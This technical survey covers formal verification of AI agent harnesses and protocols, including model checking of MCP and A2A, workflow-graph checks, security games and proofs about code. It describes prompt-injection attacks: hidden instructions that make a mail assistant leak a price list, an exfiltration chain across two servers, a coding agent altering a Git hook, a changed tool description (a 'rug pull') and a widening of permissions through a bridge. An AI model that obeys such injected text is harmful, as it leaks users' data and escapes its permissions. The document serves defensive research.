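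Twelve of the 30 are liveness properties, such as AG(Req → AF Resp), which requires that every request eventually gets a response. In this notation, A means all possible continuations, G means every step and F means some later step. Ten are safety properties, such as the rule that a sub-task may start only after the sub-tasks it depends on have finished. The remaining eight concern completeness, fairness, reachability and the permitted moves between states.

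The catalogue covers coordination in detail but attackers only briefly. One safety property allows the host agent to call only validated tools, and the analysis assumes that the validation is correct. No property concerns information flow. According to Allegrini and colleagues, the host agent guards against prompt injection by clarifying the user's intent, but the associated properties require only that every request leads to clarification or a plan. A mail assistant that planned to forward the price list would satisfy them.

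The properties also conflict when a sub-task fails permanently. One property then forbids its dependents from ever starting, while another requires every planned sub-task to start eventually. The host agent must not respond until all sub-tasks have started, so the user would not even receive an error message, which breaks the rule that every request gets a response. A verifier would probably have exposed the conflict, and a benchmark suite could check its own specifications for consistency in the same way. Allegrini and colleagues leave deriving formal models from code to future work.

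Zheng and Zhang chose 11 principles for agent protocols and wrote them as invariants, which they also model-checked against five protocols:

| Principle | Definition |
|---|---|
| Identity verifiability | No action succeeds for an agent without an authenticated identity |
| Capability attestation | Cryptography ties each list of tools and capabilities to the agent that declares it |
| Delegation monotonicity | An agent passes on only permissions from its own set |
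| Prompt integrity | External inputs cannot change system prompts or control directives |
| Consent explicitness | Sensitive operations wait for the user's explicit consent |
| Audit completeness | Every operation produces an audit record |
| Fail-secure defaults | After an error or in an ambiguous state, the protocol takes the most restrictive option |
| Credential and registry integrity | Closing a session revokes its credentials |
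| Wire format integrity | Every message has a defined structure and a valid action type |
| Session lifecycle | The session rules cover every reachable state, including suspension and recovery |
| Composition safety | Security properties survive when a shared component connects several protocols |

These principles assume a much stronger attacker, who controls the network, plants instructions in tool outputs, forges lists of capabilities and exploits delegation. Timing attacks and other side channels are out of scope. A faulty system can still satisfy some of the definitions. Consent explicitness does not specify whether one consent can cover two mails, and the mail assistant's first harness wrongly allows this. The formula for audit completeness requires only that there be at least as many audit records as messages, so a system would pass if it logged one message twice and never logged another.

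Security can also be defined, as in cryptography, by a game between an attacker and the system. Let φ(prompt, context, result) be 1 if a result is acceptable and 0 otherwise. Without an attacker, the system must give acceptable results with probability at least p. The attacker has a stated list of powers, such as seeing the language model's internals, altering its training data or planting text in the context, and wins if φ is 0. The attacker's *advantage* is its probability of winning minus the allowed failure rate, 1 − p. If an assistant may fail 5% of the time and an attacker makes it fail 12% of the time, the advantage is 7 percentage points. The system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

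Games handle randomness naturally and count both unhelpful and harmful answers as failures. They also allow proofs by parts. If one component proposes useful actions and another reliably filters out harmful ones, a theorem can bound the failures of the combination. But no known algorithm computes φ when it stands for "correct, useful and harmless", so a benchmark would have to replace it with something like the approval rule. And because φ looks at one result at a time, it can't detect violations that appear only when results are compared, which is also true of a trace property. It accepts "Thursday" with 40 and "Friday" with 60.

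| Requirement | Allegrini and colleagues | Zheng and Zhang | Cryptographic game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a sensitive action | No | Yes, but reuse is left open | If φ includes it |
| Least privilege | No | No | If φ includes it |
| Limits on delegation | No | Yes | If φ includes it |
| Progress on the task | Yes | No | If φ includes it |
| Random behaviour | No | No | Yes |
| Noninterference | No | Only an approximation between protocols | No |

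A benchmark designer could take delegation and consent rules from Zheng and Zhang and progress rules from Allegrini and colleagues, but would have to write new items for noninterference and least privilege.

### The language model as an unrestricted chooser

No existing formal model predicts what a large language model will do with an arbitrary message. The usual solution, as in the mail assistant's formal model, is to assume that the language model may take any action the harness offers, so the proof is only about the harness.

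A proof of a trace property applies to the real assistant if all of the assistant's actions pass through the harness. Every run of the real assistant is then also a run of the formal model, so if no run of the formal model violates the specification, no real run does. The company does not have to trust the language model, and the proof remains valid even if a stranger deceives the language model or the vendor replaces it with a new version.

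This kind of proof does not cover bad choices among permitted actions. The assistant could summarize a message falsely, or send an insulting mail to a customer before it has opened any confidential file. It could also request approval so often that the employee stops reading the requests. *Agent libOS* has a similar limit. It checks permissions and information flow when the agent calls a tool, but it does not claim to stop untrusted data from redirecting the agent's plan. Other systems, such as CaMeL, derive the plan from trusted input before the agent reads untrusted data, so the stranger's line could not add a "send" step to a plan for writing a summary.

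Liveness properties usually fail with an unrestricted chooser. For example, the requirement that every request gets a response is false because the chooser may read the same message forever. A verifier could prove many of Allegrini and colleagues' 12 liveness properties only by assuming that the language model eventually makes progress, which requires some of the trust in the model that the method was meant to avoid. A reachability proof that the host agent *can* reply shows only that some run of the formal model ends in a reply, and the real language model may never take that path.

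Hyperproperties need even more care because, as Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* warns, removing some of a system's possible runs can make a secure system insecure. Suppose the formal model lets the assistant name either day whatever the figure, but the real language model follows the stranger's instruction and always names Thursday for 40 and Friday for 60. The formal model satisfies a weak definition of secrecy, under which the outsider can never rule out either figure. The real model's runs are a subset of the permitted ones, yet they reveal the figure. The stronger definition, which requires equal outputs, can reject a secure system, because a free choice between the two days violates it even when the figure doesn't affect the choice.

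One solution is to treat the language model as an unknown function that takes the text it has read and some random numbers, and returns the next action. The proof must hold for every such function, so it still requires no trust in the language model. But the formal model has to track which text the language model has read. If the secret has not reached that text, the next action cannot depend on the secret.

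### What the NIST proof assumes and rules out

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports a shift to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that the proof was published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* and concludes that, for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that can defeat it. If this applied to every kind of guardrail, proofs about harnesses would be pointless.

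The argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts with a policy that blocks certain prompts. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a bad prompt by adding a harmless sentence. A *checker* accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.

The proof then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

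1. Consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it.
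4. This search program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount for the rest of its code. For large n it is much shorter than n bits.
5. A short program would then output a prompt that no short program can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, although it is often true.

The steps establish that some truths about prompts are unprovable, but those truths concern the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. The argument even assumes that a program can recognize the blocked prompts, since the search program must be able to list them. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the theorem. A policy that blocked every prompt would be subject to the same unprovable truths, yet no prompt would evade it.

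Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and a filter may have no way to tell which. Real systems limit the length of prompts, but there are still far too many possible prompts to test. The adapted attacks by Nasr and colleagues also support the practical conclusion that filters need continual updating.

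Vassilev defines guardrails broadly, to include approval workflows and limits on tools, but the conclusion does not extend to all of these. The repaired mail harness shows why. It checks whether an unused approval exists, not whether a message is hostile, and the proof covers every possible message because it allows the language model to do anything in response. A suite can include such rules without contradicting the theorem. An item requiring a proof that a filter blocks all harmful prompts would first need a definition of "harmful".

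### The debate on guaranteed safe AI

Supporters of the *guaranteed safe AI* research programme want proofs about the effects of a whole AI system, including the choices that a harness permits. Their design combines a formal model of how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification under that model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of giving an absolute guarantee.

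Supporters argue that tests cannot provide enough assurance for very capable systems, because a test covers only the situations somebody thought to try. They also point out that a proof is usually much easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI could therefore write a plan or a program together with a proof, and a small trusted checker could reject anything unproven, without anyone having to analyse the AI's internal workings.

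Critics reply that the other two parts are the difficult ones. They argue that a proof based on a mistaken description of the world gives false confidence, and that physical and social surroundings are too complicated to describe accurately enough. They add that "harm" has no mathematical definition. For the mail assistant, a specification of acceptable effects would have to cover how a supplier might use a quoted price months later.

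A more radical objection is that such verification is impossible in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) bases this claim partly on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. It uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a related result about finite structures, to argue that the obstacle remains even though real hardware is finite. It also extends the argument to self-modifying systems and chains of AI supervisors.

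These theorems rule out a verifier that gives the right answer for every system. Proofs about a particular system are still possible, as the mail harness shows, and a verifier may answer "unknown" when it cannot decide. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also concerns structures with no limit on their size, while any given machine has a fixed size. Supporters can therefore accept the theorems and still require developers to build systems that come with proofs. This answer is weaker for an AI that rewrites itself, because every new version would need a new proof, and the theorems do not guarantee that one could be found.

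The objection about the world is harder to answer. Supporters propose cautious formal models that allow for many possible outcomes, with a monitor that halts the system when observations fall outside what the models allow. They also suggest starting with narrow engineering domains. The success of this approach depends largely on how often the models omit a relevant effect. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the missing effect was a link preview in a chat program. That environment was made entirely of software and was far simpler than the world that a proof about a general-purpose AI would have to describe.

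## Model checking of agent protocols and workflows

The mail assistant's formal model was small enough to write by hand. Real agents connect to tools and to each other through shared protocols, which are specified in long English documents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to *servers*, programs that offer tools such as fetching a web page or reading a file. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate tasks to another. A weakness in such a protocol can affect every harness that uses it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a figure of 97 million monthly downloads for MCP's software libraries.

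### From English text to a counterexample

TLA+ is a language for writing formal models as states and steps. The writer defines *Init*, a condition on the starting state, and *Next*, which determines what may change in one step. The formula

Init ∧ □[Next]_vars

then describes every possible run. The system starts in a state that satisfies Init, and each step either follows Next or leaves all the variables unchanged. The model checker TLC takes such a formal model and an invariant, and searches for a reachable state that breaks the invariant.

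Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, describe a procedure called AgentThread that leads from a protocol's documents to a formal model and back to real software:

1. People collect the protocol's documents, data formats and software libraries, and rank them, so that a binding text overrides an example when the two disagree.
2. A partly automated extractor picks out every clause that affects behaviour or security. It records whom the clause binds and whether it is a *must*, a *should* or a *may*, and it marks clauses with more than one reading.
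3. The clauses become records of possible steps. Each record names the actor, the trigger, and the facts that the step reads and changes. It also assigns the step to the protocol, to the environment (a credential expires, for example) or to an attacker.
4. A compiler translates the records into TLA+. An ambiguous clause becomes a free choice, so TLC explores every reading.
5. TLC checks each invariant in a separate run, because it stops at the first violation.
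6. An adapter, which people write for each software library, turns the steps of the counterexample into real calls and tests the invariant after each one.

One of the invariants concerns credentials, the tokens that prove a program's right to use a service. When a session closes, its credential should stop working:

□(session = closed → credential = revoked)

A stripped-down version of the MCP case needs only two variables. TLC lists the states one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on, ignoring any state it has already seen. It therefore finds the shortest counterexample first:

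| Step | Action | Session | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | None | None |
| 1 | Open a session | Open | Valid |
| 2 | Close the session | Closed | Valid |

The last row violates the invariant without any action by an attacker. When Zheng and colleagues tested the MCP library, it did not revoke the credential either. MCP's documents only recommend limits on a credential's lifetime, so the team classed this as a missing safeguard rather than a breach of the standard.

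A counterexample can also be a false alarm, either because the formal model contains an assumption that the documents don't support or because the documents are too vague to determine what should happen. The procedure has a label for each case. The team does not report how many counterexamples received these labels, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Results for five protocols

Zheng and Zhang published a first account, *AgentRFC*, in March 2026, three months before the AgentThread paper. Both papers cover MCP, A2A and three less common protocols, and check the same 11 principles.

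| | *AgentRFC*, by Zheng and Zhang | AgentThread, by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed checks of single protocols | 33 | 35 |
| Tests against real software | 42 | 80 |
| Formal models of joined protocols | 5 | 8 |
| Failed checks of joined protocols | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

The two papers share their first two authors and nearly all of their procedure. *AgentRFC* promised a complete version with full results once the affected developers had time to respond, and AgentThread is very probably that version. The counts in the two columns therefore overlap, and the later paper does not independently confirm the earlier one.

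The team assessed one protocol, ANP, differently in its two papers. In March it expanded the name as Agent Negotiation Protocol, worked from a white paper with vague rules for closing sessions, and called the protocol the least mature of the group. In June it used the name Agent Network Protocol and credited the protocol with the strongest built-in security of the five, including encryption and verified identities. The protocol may have changed, or the team may have relied on different documents. Neither paper links to its formal models, so outsiders cannot tell which.

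AgentThread applies 11 checks to each of five protocols. Of the 55 combinations, 35 failed, 10 passed and 10 did not apply. All five protocols failed the checks on credentials, user consent, audit records and safe behaviour after errors. But a failure often means only that the protocol's documents don't specify the behaviour being checked. For example, A2A has no rule on how far a delegated permission may extend, so TLC easily finds a run in which an agent passes on more permission than it received. This gap is in the design, so an implementation that follows A2A exactly can still have it.

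Tool outputs are different, because MCP's documents say that servers *must* sanitize them. The team sent five texts with hidden instructions through the MCP library, and all five came out unchanged. Three official example servers also let every test instruction through. This breaches the standard, but the obligation is hard to meet. A server that fetches a web page has to return whatever text the page contains, and deciding which sentences are hostile raises the same problem as defining a "harmful" prompt.

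The failure the team rates as most severe concerns the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. The protocol does not restrict where an agent can write files. An instruction hidden in a code repository could make the agent alter a script that the version-control program Git runs before every commit, and the script would then run the attacker's commands on the developer's machine.

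The main results list 12 of the 35 failures as confirmed in software, but a separate summary of the tests marks eight more combinations as confirmed, which would make 20. The TLC runs on single protocols report only 24 violated checks, so some of the 35 findings seem to come from reading the documents rather than from a counterexample.

A protocol, an invariant, a counterexample and a replayed test come close to forming a benchmark item. The papers list the library versions tested, so another group could rebuild the tests with some effort, but it would first have to decide what each item includes. In MCP, the formal model failed a check that unauthorized requests are rejected, but the software passed because the underlying web connection blocked the request. The verdict on that item is "violated" if the system description covers only the session, but "holds" if it also includes the connection.

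### Protocols joined by a bridge

The security company Snyk described an attack that needs two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files to plain text. The agent fetches a page with a hidden instruction, which makes it read a private file through the second server and send the contents to the attacker through the first. Each server works as its makers intended. The missing rule is that text from the web must not authorize reading a file and sending it away, which is not a rule about either server alone.

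Zheng and colleagues look for such failures by joining two formal models through a *bridge*, the program that carries information from one protocol to the other. They keep the steps of both protocols, add the bridge's own steps, and check whether each protocol's guarantees survive. For MCP and A2A, TLC found this run:

1. An MCP tool returns text with a hidden instruction, and nothing sanitizes it.
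2. The bridge passes the text to the A2A side as part of a task.
3. An agent on the A2A side ends up with a permission beyond its original grant.
4. Neither protocol's audit records contain the whole sequence, because the bridge lies outside both.

Delegation between agents can bypass consent in a similar way. Suppose the company lets the mail assistant pass meetings to a calendar agent, which can send invitations to outsiders. The assistant could put a figure from the price list into an invitation. The approval check on the send tool would still work, but the invitation would not go through it. A proof about the mail harness alone would still be valid, but it would no longer show that the price list is protected.

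The failure rate probably fell from 20 of 21 checks to 30 of 43 because AgentThread added 12 checks that a well-behaved bridge should pass, such as that it does not invent a login, and not because the protocols became safer. If all 12 passed, 30 of the other 31 failed, which is close to the earlier rate. Checks that nearly always fail are of limited use for comparing verifiers, because a verifier that always answers "violated" would get nearly all of them right.

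For most of the eight combinations, the evidence also comes only from formal models. The team ran software tests on two, a chain of MCP servers and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol. For the second, it drew its four findings from inspecting code and ran the software in only one test, which confirmed that a hidden instruction could be injected. It had no production bridge between MCP and A2A to test. The results show that the protocols' documents permit these failures, which is weaker evidence than finding them in a product.

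For a benchmark, each faulty bridge would need a repaired version with the expected verdict "holds". These would be fairly easy to make, since every bridge in the formal models has an explicit list of rights, such as writing to the agent's context or using the network. A designer could remove one right, confirm that the counterexample disappears, and then check that the agent can still do its job, because a restriction that stops an attack can also block legitimate work. For example, Acharya and Gupta propose a policy that states, for every pair of tools, whether the second may run after the first. Forbidding "read file, then send mail" would stop the theft of the price list, but it would also stop the mail assistant from quoting a price to a supplier. They have not implemented their design, and they list proofs that carry over from single components to combinations as an open problem.

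Someone also has to be responsible for the repair. Zheng and colleagues recorded who is responsible for each control in four of the protocols and found that only one security control, ANP's identity check, had both a named owner and working enforcement. None of the four assigned responsibility for bridges. A benchmark item about a bridge should therefore state which program is expected to enforce the rule.

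### Workflow graphs

In some agent frameworks, the developer lays out the steps in advance as a graph. The nodes are language model calls, tool calls, routing decisions and human reviews, and the edges show which steps may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK programs, so the developer doesn't have to write a formal model. It then runs six structural checks, most of which are simple searches through the graph.

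One of their examples is a workflow that sorts incoming mail by urgency. The developer added a step that drafts replies to normal mail but forgot to connect it to the step that sends them, so urgent mail still gets answered while normal mail silently goes unanswered. The tool reports the path from the start to the stuck node. A test would find the fault only if it happened to include a normal message.

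The team wrote 18 workflows to evaluate the tool. Five have a structural defect, such as a dead end or an exit that no path reaches, and the tool found all five. Ten fail a rule that requires human approval. The team put the defects in deliberately, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such faults are in real products.

The 55% approval figure comes from a weak check, which requires only that a human review exists somewhere in the graph. A workflow in which an employee reviews calendar entries but confidential mail goes out unreviewed would pass. The tool also offers a stricter check, which deletes all the human nodes and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. The expected answers are also uncertain. The team counts one of the ten failures as a false alarm and reports a precision of 0.75 for the weaker check, excluding cases it calls arguable. Those figures imply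 three clear violations and six arguable ones.

Agentproof can also check rules about order. It turns each rule into a small automaton, a machine that changes state as events occur, and follows every path through the graph and the automaton together. The authors wrote 15 such rules, and one that they list as "deploy approval" reads

deploy → F approve

where F means "at some later step". A workflow that installs new software and asks for approval afterwards satisfies this rule. According to the published definition of the automaton, a violation occurs only when a second deployment comes before the approval, so a run with one deployment and no approval at all passes too. The rule language has no operators for the past, which the mail assistant's approval rule uses. All 15 rules fit the language, but the same people designed both, as the team acknowledges.

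The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, while the 18 workflows have between 5 and 12 nodes each. The method is fast because it tracks little besides the agent's position in the graph. It could not distinguish the mail assistant's faulty harness from the repaired one, since both allow the same sequences of steps and differ only in whether the harness discards an approval after it is used. The graph must also be correct. For LangGraph, the tool identifies a human review by the word "human" in the node's name, so a step called "human_resources_lookup" would presumably count as one.

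Of all these studies, Agentproof offers the most ready-made material. The tool, the workflows, the rules and a script that repeats the whole evaluation are public under a licence that allows reuse. The mail-sorting workflow also has a version written in the language of SPIN, an older model checker, so two kinds of verifier could already run on the same item. Anyone building a benchmark suite from this material would have to settle the arguable labels first, rewrite the approval rules, and add workflows from people who did not build the tool.

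### Checking recorded runs

*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, has "model checking" in its title, but its most successful method examines recorded traces of completed runs, so the method's verdicts cover only those runs.

The evaluation used 15 synthetic scenarios, each with a violation and a safe counterpart. In one, the agent copies personal data into its memory and sends it out three steps later. The trace checker, which uses temporal logic formulas, scored 86.67% (13 of 15). A much simpler method, which tests conditions before and after each action, scored 80% (12 of 15). The one-scenario difference is not statistically significant. A live monitor based on the same kind of formulas scored 6.67% (1 of 15), because many violations stretched over more steps than its time limit allowed.

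The preprint also offers 23 rule templates, and one of them repeats the flaw in Agentproof's deployment rule. It requires a person to confirm a critical action within the *next* k steps, so the agent can act before it gets confirmation. Another template forbids sending an email directly after deleting a file. In its example of a violation, the agent deletes a temporary file and emails a summary, as the user asked, but doesn't get approval in between. Many readers would call that run safe. Such errors are easy to make in temporal logic, and a benchmark that copied published rules without testing them would contain the same errors.

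According to the preprint, the scenarios and raw results are available as supplementary material. Before the scenarios are reused to test trace checkers, each should include its recorded trace. Each scenario has a fixed label, but the evaluation generated the trace by running a live agent on a prompt. If the language model behaves differently in a later run, the label may no longer match the trace.

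### How fast the state space grows

A workflow graph has one state per node, but a formal model of several agents has to combine the states of all of them. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rules for how a group of agents should share files and exchange messages. TLC then searches for a violation, and the language model repairs the rules until TLC finds none. Of the 48 tasks tested, 30 passed at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs.

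In one family of tasks, agents edit shared files and use locks so that no two edit the same file at once. Three agents with three locks produce 525 states, and seven agents with seven locks produce 2.1 million. Each additional agent and lock multiplies the number of states by about eight. At that rate, ten agents with ten locks would produce roughly a billion states.

Messages complicate this further because they can arrive in different orders. The largest formal model, with seven agents, six locks and 17 message channels, had 7.7 million states, while a medical task with the same number of agents had about 21,000. The number of agents alone is therefore a poor measure of an item's difficulty. TLC still finished every task in under a minute.

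These searches finish only because researchers limit them. A message queue could grow forever, so Xia and colleagues give each queue a maximum length and make TLC report a violation if any run exceeds it. This is a sensible rule for a benchmark, because a verifier that silently cut off longer runs could return "holds" for a system it had only partly searched.

Zheng and colleagues limit their searches to 12 operations and a handful of sessions, tools and messages. They argue that larger numbers would mostly add repetitions of the same patterns, and that the known attacks need only one or two servers. These limits are reasonable for finding violations, since a counterexample within them is also a counterexample in any larger system that allows the same steps. But a passed check only rules out violations within the limits. For example, a mail harness that stored approvals in a 20-entry list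 and mishandled the twenty-first would pass every search of 12 operations. An expected verdict of "holds" therefore needs either stated limits or a proof that doesn't depend on any.

Such a proof uses an invariant, as in the repaired mail assistant. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) combines the two methods to test whether AI agents can write proofs in TLA+. In one example, several nodes share a resource and only the holder of a token may use it. The agent proposes an invariant, TLC looks for a counterexample in a small version of the system, and the agent uses any counterexample to correct the invariant. A separate proof checker then establishes the result. This approach would let a benchmark include "holds" items of unlimited size, but each item would take much more work.

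### Workflows that the agent invents while running

Agentproof needs the graph before the agent starts, but some frameworks let an agent add steps or recruit other agents during a run. Xavier and colleagues suggest either forbidding such changes or checking the graph again after each one, which would be quick enough. But many agents have no graph. The mail assistant's language model chooses every tool call freely, so its graph would contain an edge from each tool to every other. Some path would always reach the send tool without going through the employee, so the strict approval check would always fail. The formal model therefore has to describe the harness's memory as well as the order of the tools.

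Language model agents can deviate from a plan that has passed model checking. Xia and colleagues put the verified rules into each agent's prompt and had a monitor block any message or lock that the rules did not mention, but the monitor did not enforce the order of the steps. In a direct comparison, agents got stuck in 14.1% of runs with verified rules and in 31.1% with unverified ones. TLC had found the verified rules free of deadlock, but some agents still got stuck because they skipped or rearranged steps. The 14.1% also includes agents that kept busy without making progress, which TLC did not check for. The team proposes that the monitor also track each agent's position in its rules.

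The set of tools can change as well. An MCP server may alter a tool's description after the user has approved it, an attack that Acharya and Gupta call a rug pull. They define *tool integrity* as the requirement that, whenever the agent calls tool t at step i, the tool's definition is the one the user approved:

□(call(t) → defᵢ(t) = def_approved(t))

A harness can enforce this by storing a fingerprint of the approved definition and checking the current definition against it before each call. The fingerprint covers only the published definition, so the check would miss a change to the program behind it if the text stayed the same.

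For the mail assistant, an unrestricted chooser covers every workflow the language model could produce from the four known tools. It does not cover a fifth tool that appears mid-run, such as one that posts to a public chat, because the formal model has no step for it. A benchmark item would therefore have to either state that the harness rejects unknown tools, or model their addition as a possible step and give the verifier a rule for what they may do.

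## Proofs about running code, and failures outside what was proved

The repaired mail assistant passes every check on its formal model, but the company runs a program, and the program can differ from the formal model in a way that brings the fault back. Suppose the harness sends mail with these three lines:

```
if secret_read and not approved: return
deliver(mail)
approved = False
```

They look like a faithful copy of the repaired design, but `deliver` hands the mail to the mail server and then waits for a receipt. If the connection drops during that wait, the function stops with an error before reaching the last line, and the old approval stays on record, where it can be used for a second mail. The formal model leaves out this case because it treats sending a mail and cancelling the approval as one step. Moving the last line above `deliver` removes the fault, although the employee may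 then have to approve a mail again if it was never sent.

### From the formal model to the program

To rule out such differences, a proof has to show that every run of the program corresponds to a run of the formal model. This relation is called *refinement*. Let α be a function that takes a state of the program, with all its variables, and returns the corresponding state of the formal model. The proof must show that α takes the program's starting state to a starting state of the formal model, and that for every program step from s to s′

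α(s) → α(s′) is a step of the formal model, or α(s) = α(s′)

The second case is needed because a program takes many small steps for each step of the formal model. If α also preserves visible events, such as sending an email, any trace property of the formal model also holds for the program. The three lines above fail this test when the connection drops. The program has sent the email, so A should be false, but it still has an approval on record.

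Many proofs cover only a formal model, not the running code. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) examines how two phones keep changing the keys that encrypt their messages. The analysis covers messages that arrive out of order and every possible theft of keys, but it applies to the protocol's design and not to programming errors in the app. Verifying a design alone can still be worthwhile. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers working on the Monad blockchain began verifying a balance check before anyone had written the code, and found a fault in the design within weeks. They later proved that the C++ function does the same as their formal model.

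A program can also derive the formal model from the source code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes this approach for the company's cryptographic library. Engineers turn a published standard into a specification in Lean, the proof language that VeriBench also uses. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, and a proof shows that the translated code meets the specification. This avoids writing the model by hand, but the proof relies on the translator and on the Rust compiler, which produces the instructions that the processor executes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) lists the Rust compiler among the programs in which Anthropic's researchers found new bugs.

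A proof about the compiled instructions removes the need to trust the compiler, but it is long and requires a formal description of the processor. *SafeJIT* (2026) verified an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C, and the proofs for two kinds of processor take about 485,000 lines of Lean, or about 75 lines of proof per line of C. An earlier version without the speed optimizations needed 45 lines of proof per line of C.

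### Anthropic and Theorem: 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specializes in program verification, reported proofs about the machine code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from the libraries' *fuzz tests*, as a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, explains. A fuzz test feeds a function huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for a crash. Anthropic's language model Claude turned these tests into specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the functions through which data enters a library. For an entry point f with stated conditions P on its input, the specification has roughly this form:

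for every input x: P(x) → f does not crash on x

Rocq, an independent proof checker, then verified the proofs, so nobody had to take Claude's reasoning on trust.

The work also exposed hundreds of bugs. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzz test would rarely include such an input, and a model checker limited to small inputs would miss the bug. Another depended on the order in which a program used its file handles, and a third let a caller bypass a restriction on loading files. Claude repaired faults it had found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

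Anthropic limits the guarantee to the properties, inputs and assumptions written into each proof. The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, have all their library code built in, and run on a RISC-V processor in a modelled Linux environment. Most office servers use other processors, and compiling the same library for one of them produces different instructions, so the proof does not directly apply. A mail harness that handled two tool calls at once would also fall outside the proofs.

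For agent security, the larger limitation is the property being proved. The mail assistant's faulty harness sends an email that nobody approved, without ever crashing.

### Google DeepMind: Signal's core code

The properties that Google DeepMind proved about the messaging app Signal, in work announced on 10 November 2026, say much more about security. They include keeping messages secret before and after an attacker temporarily takes over a device, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The team worked on libsignal, the library that contains Signal's encryption, in its compiled form for Arm processors. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes most of the procedure:

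1. AI agents wrote Lean definitions of Arm instructions, memory and Linux processes.
2. Researchers and language models translated Signal's security goals into specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
3. The work on the protocol's mathematics produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean.
4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to connect that mathematics to the individual instructions in the compiled library.
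5. Agents audited the result and marked about 1% of the code for people to check.

The project took four weeks. But DeepMind had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes one such effort, in which Cryspen, a verification company, helped Signal's developers prove that new code cannot abort unexpectedly. Google has not disclosed the four-week project's cost.

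Lean checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that contain the specifications and describe the machine. Libnanews' *Signal*, which gives that figure, adds that the proof treats the basic cryptographic components as assumptions. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the app either, so libsignal would still meet its specification if somebody added code elsewhere in the app that copied each message to a stranger.

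DeepMind also tested whether the method could distinguish good code from bad by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. ETV Bharat reports that the system produced a machine-checked proof that each faulty version was insecure, which corresponds to the verdict "violated". Infobae reports that those versions could not be verified, which could also mean "unknown". DeepMind's own account matches ETV Bharat's. Two bugs are a small sample, since a method that catches only half of all bugs would catch both a quarter of the time.

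In both projects, AI agents wrote proofs about ordinary software, some of which a harness might use, but neither project verified an agent. The mail assistant could read attachments with a verified parser and encrypt its replies with a verified library, but it would still forward the price list if its approval check were wrong.

### Who writes the specification

Proofs are becoming cheap in some areas. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that they cost a few dollars per line of Rust on average, though the cost varies widely between algorithms and between language models. AI agents wrote about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof for that project. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an AI system built a new proof for another library that Signal uses, without changing the executable code.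 The library's developers had needed three people and five months for their own proof.

At a few dollars a line, verifying a 5,000-line permission layer might cost $10,000 to $25,000. But cryptographers can take their specifications from published standards, while no standard defines when a mail assistant needs approval. DeepMind's team spent most of its effort on specifications even though its protocol was well documented. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri, a DeepMind researcher, warned against letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to letting a candidate set their own exam.

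A separate Anthropic experiment measured how much a stated rule helps Claude find bugs. Claude Mythos 5 received old versions of four programs with 21 known bugs and had to find inputs that triggered them. The researchers counted a bug as found if the input made the old version and the corrected one behave differently. Claude had only the source code in one condition, and also received the rule that the bug broke in the other.

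| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from Claude | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The informal proofs were prose arguments that no program checked. The gap between the columns means a benchmark has to fix whether an item comes with its specification. Scores would not be comparable between a group that received the approval rule and one that had to infer it from the code.

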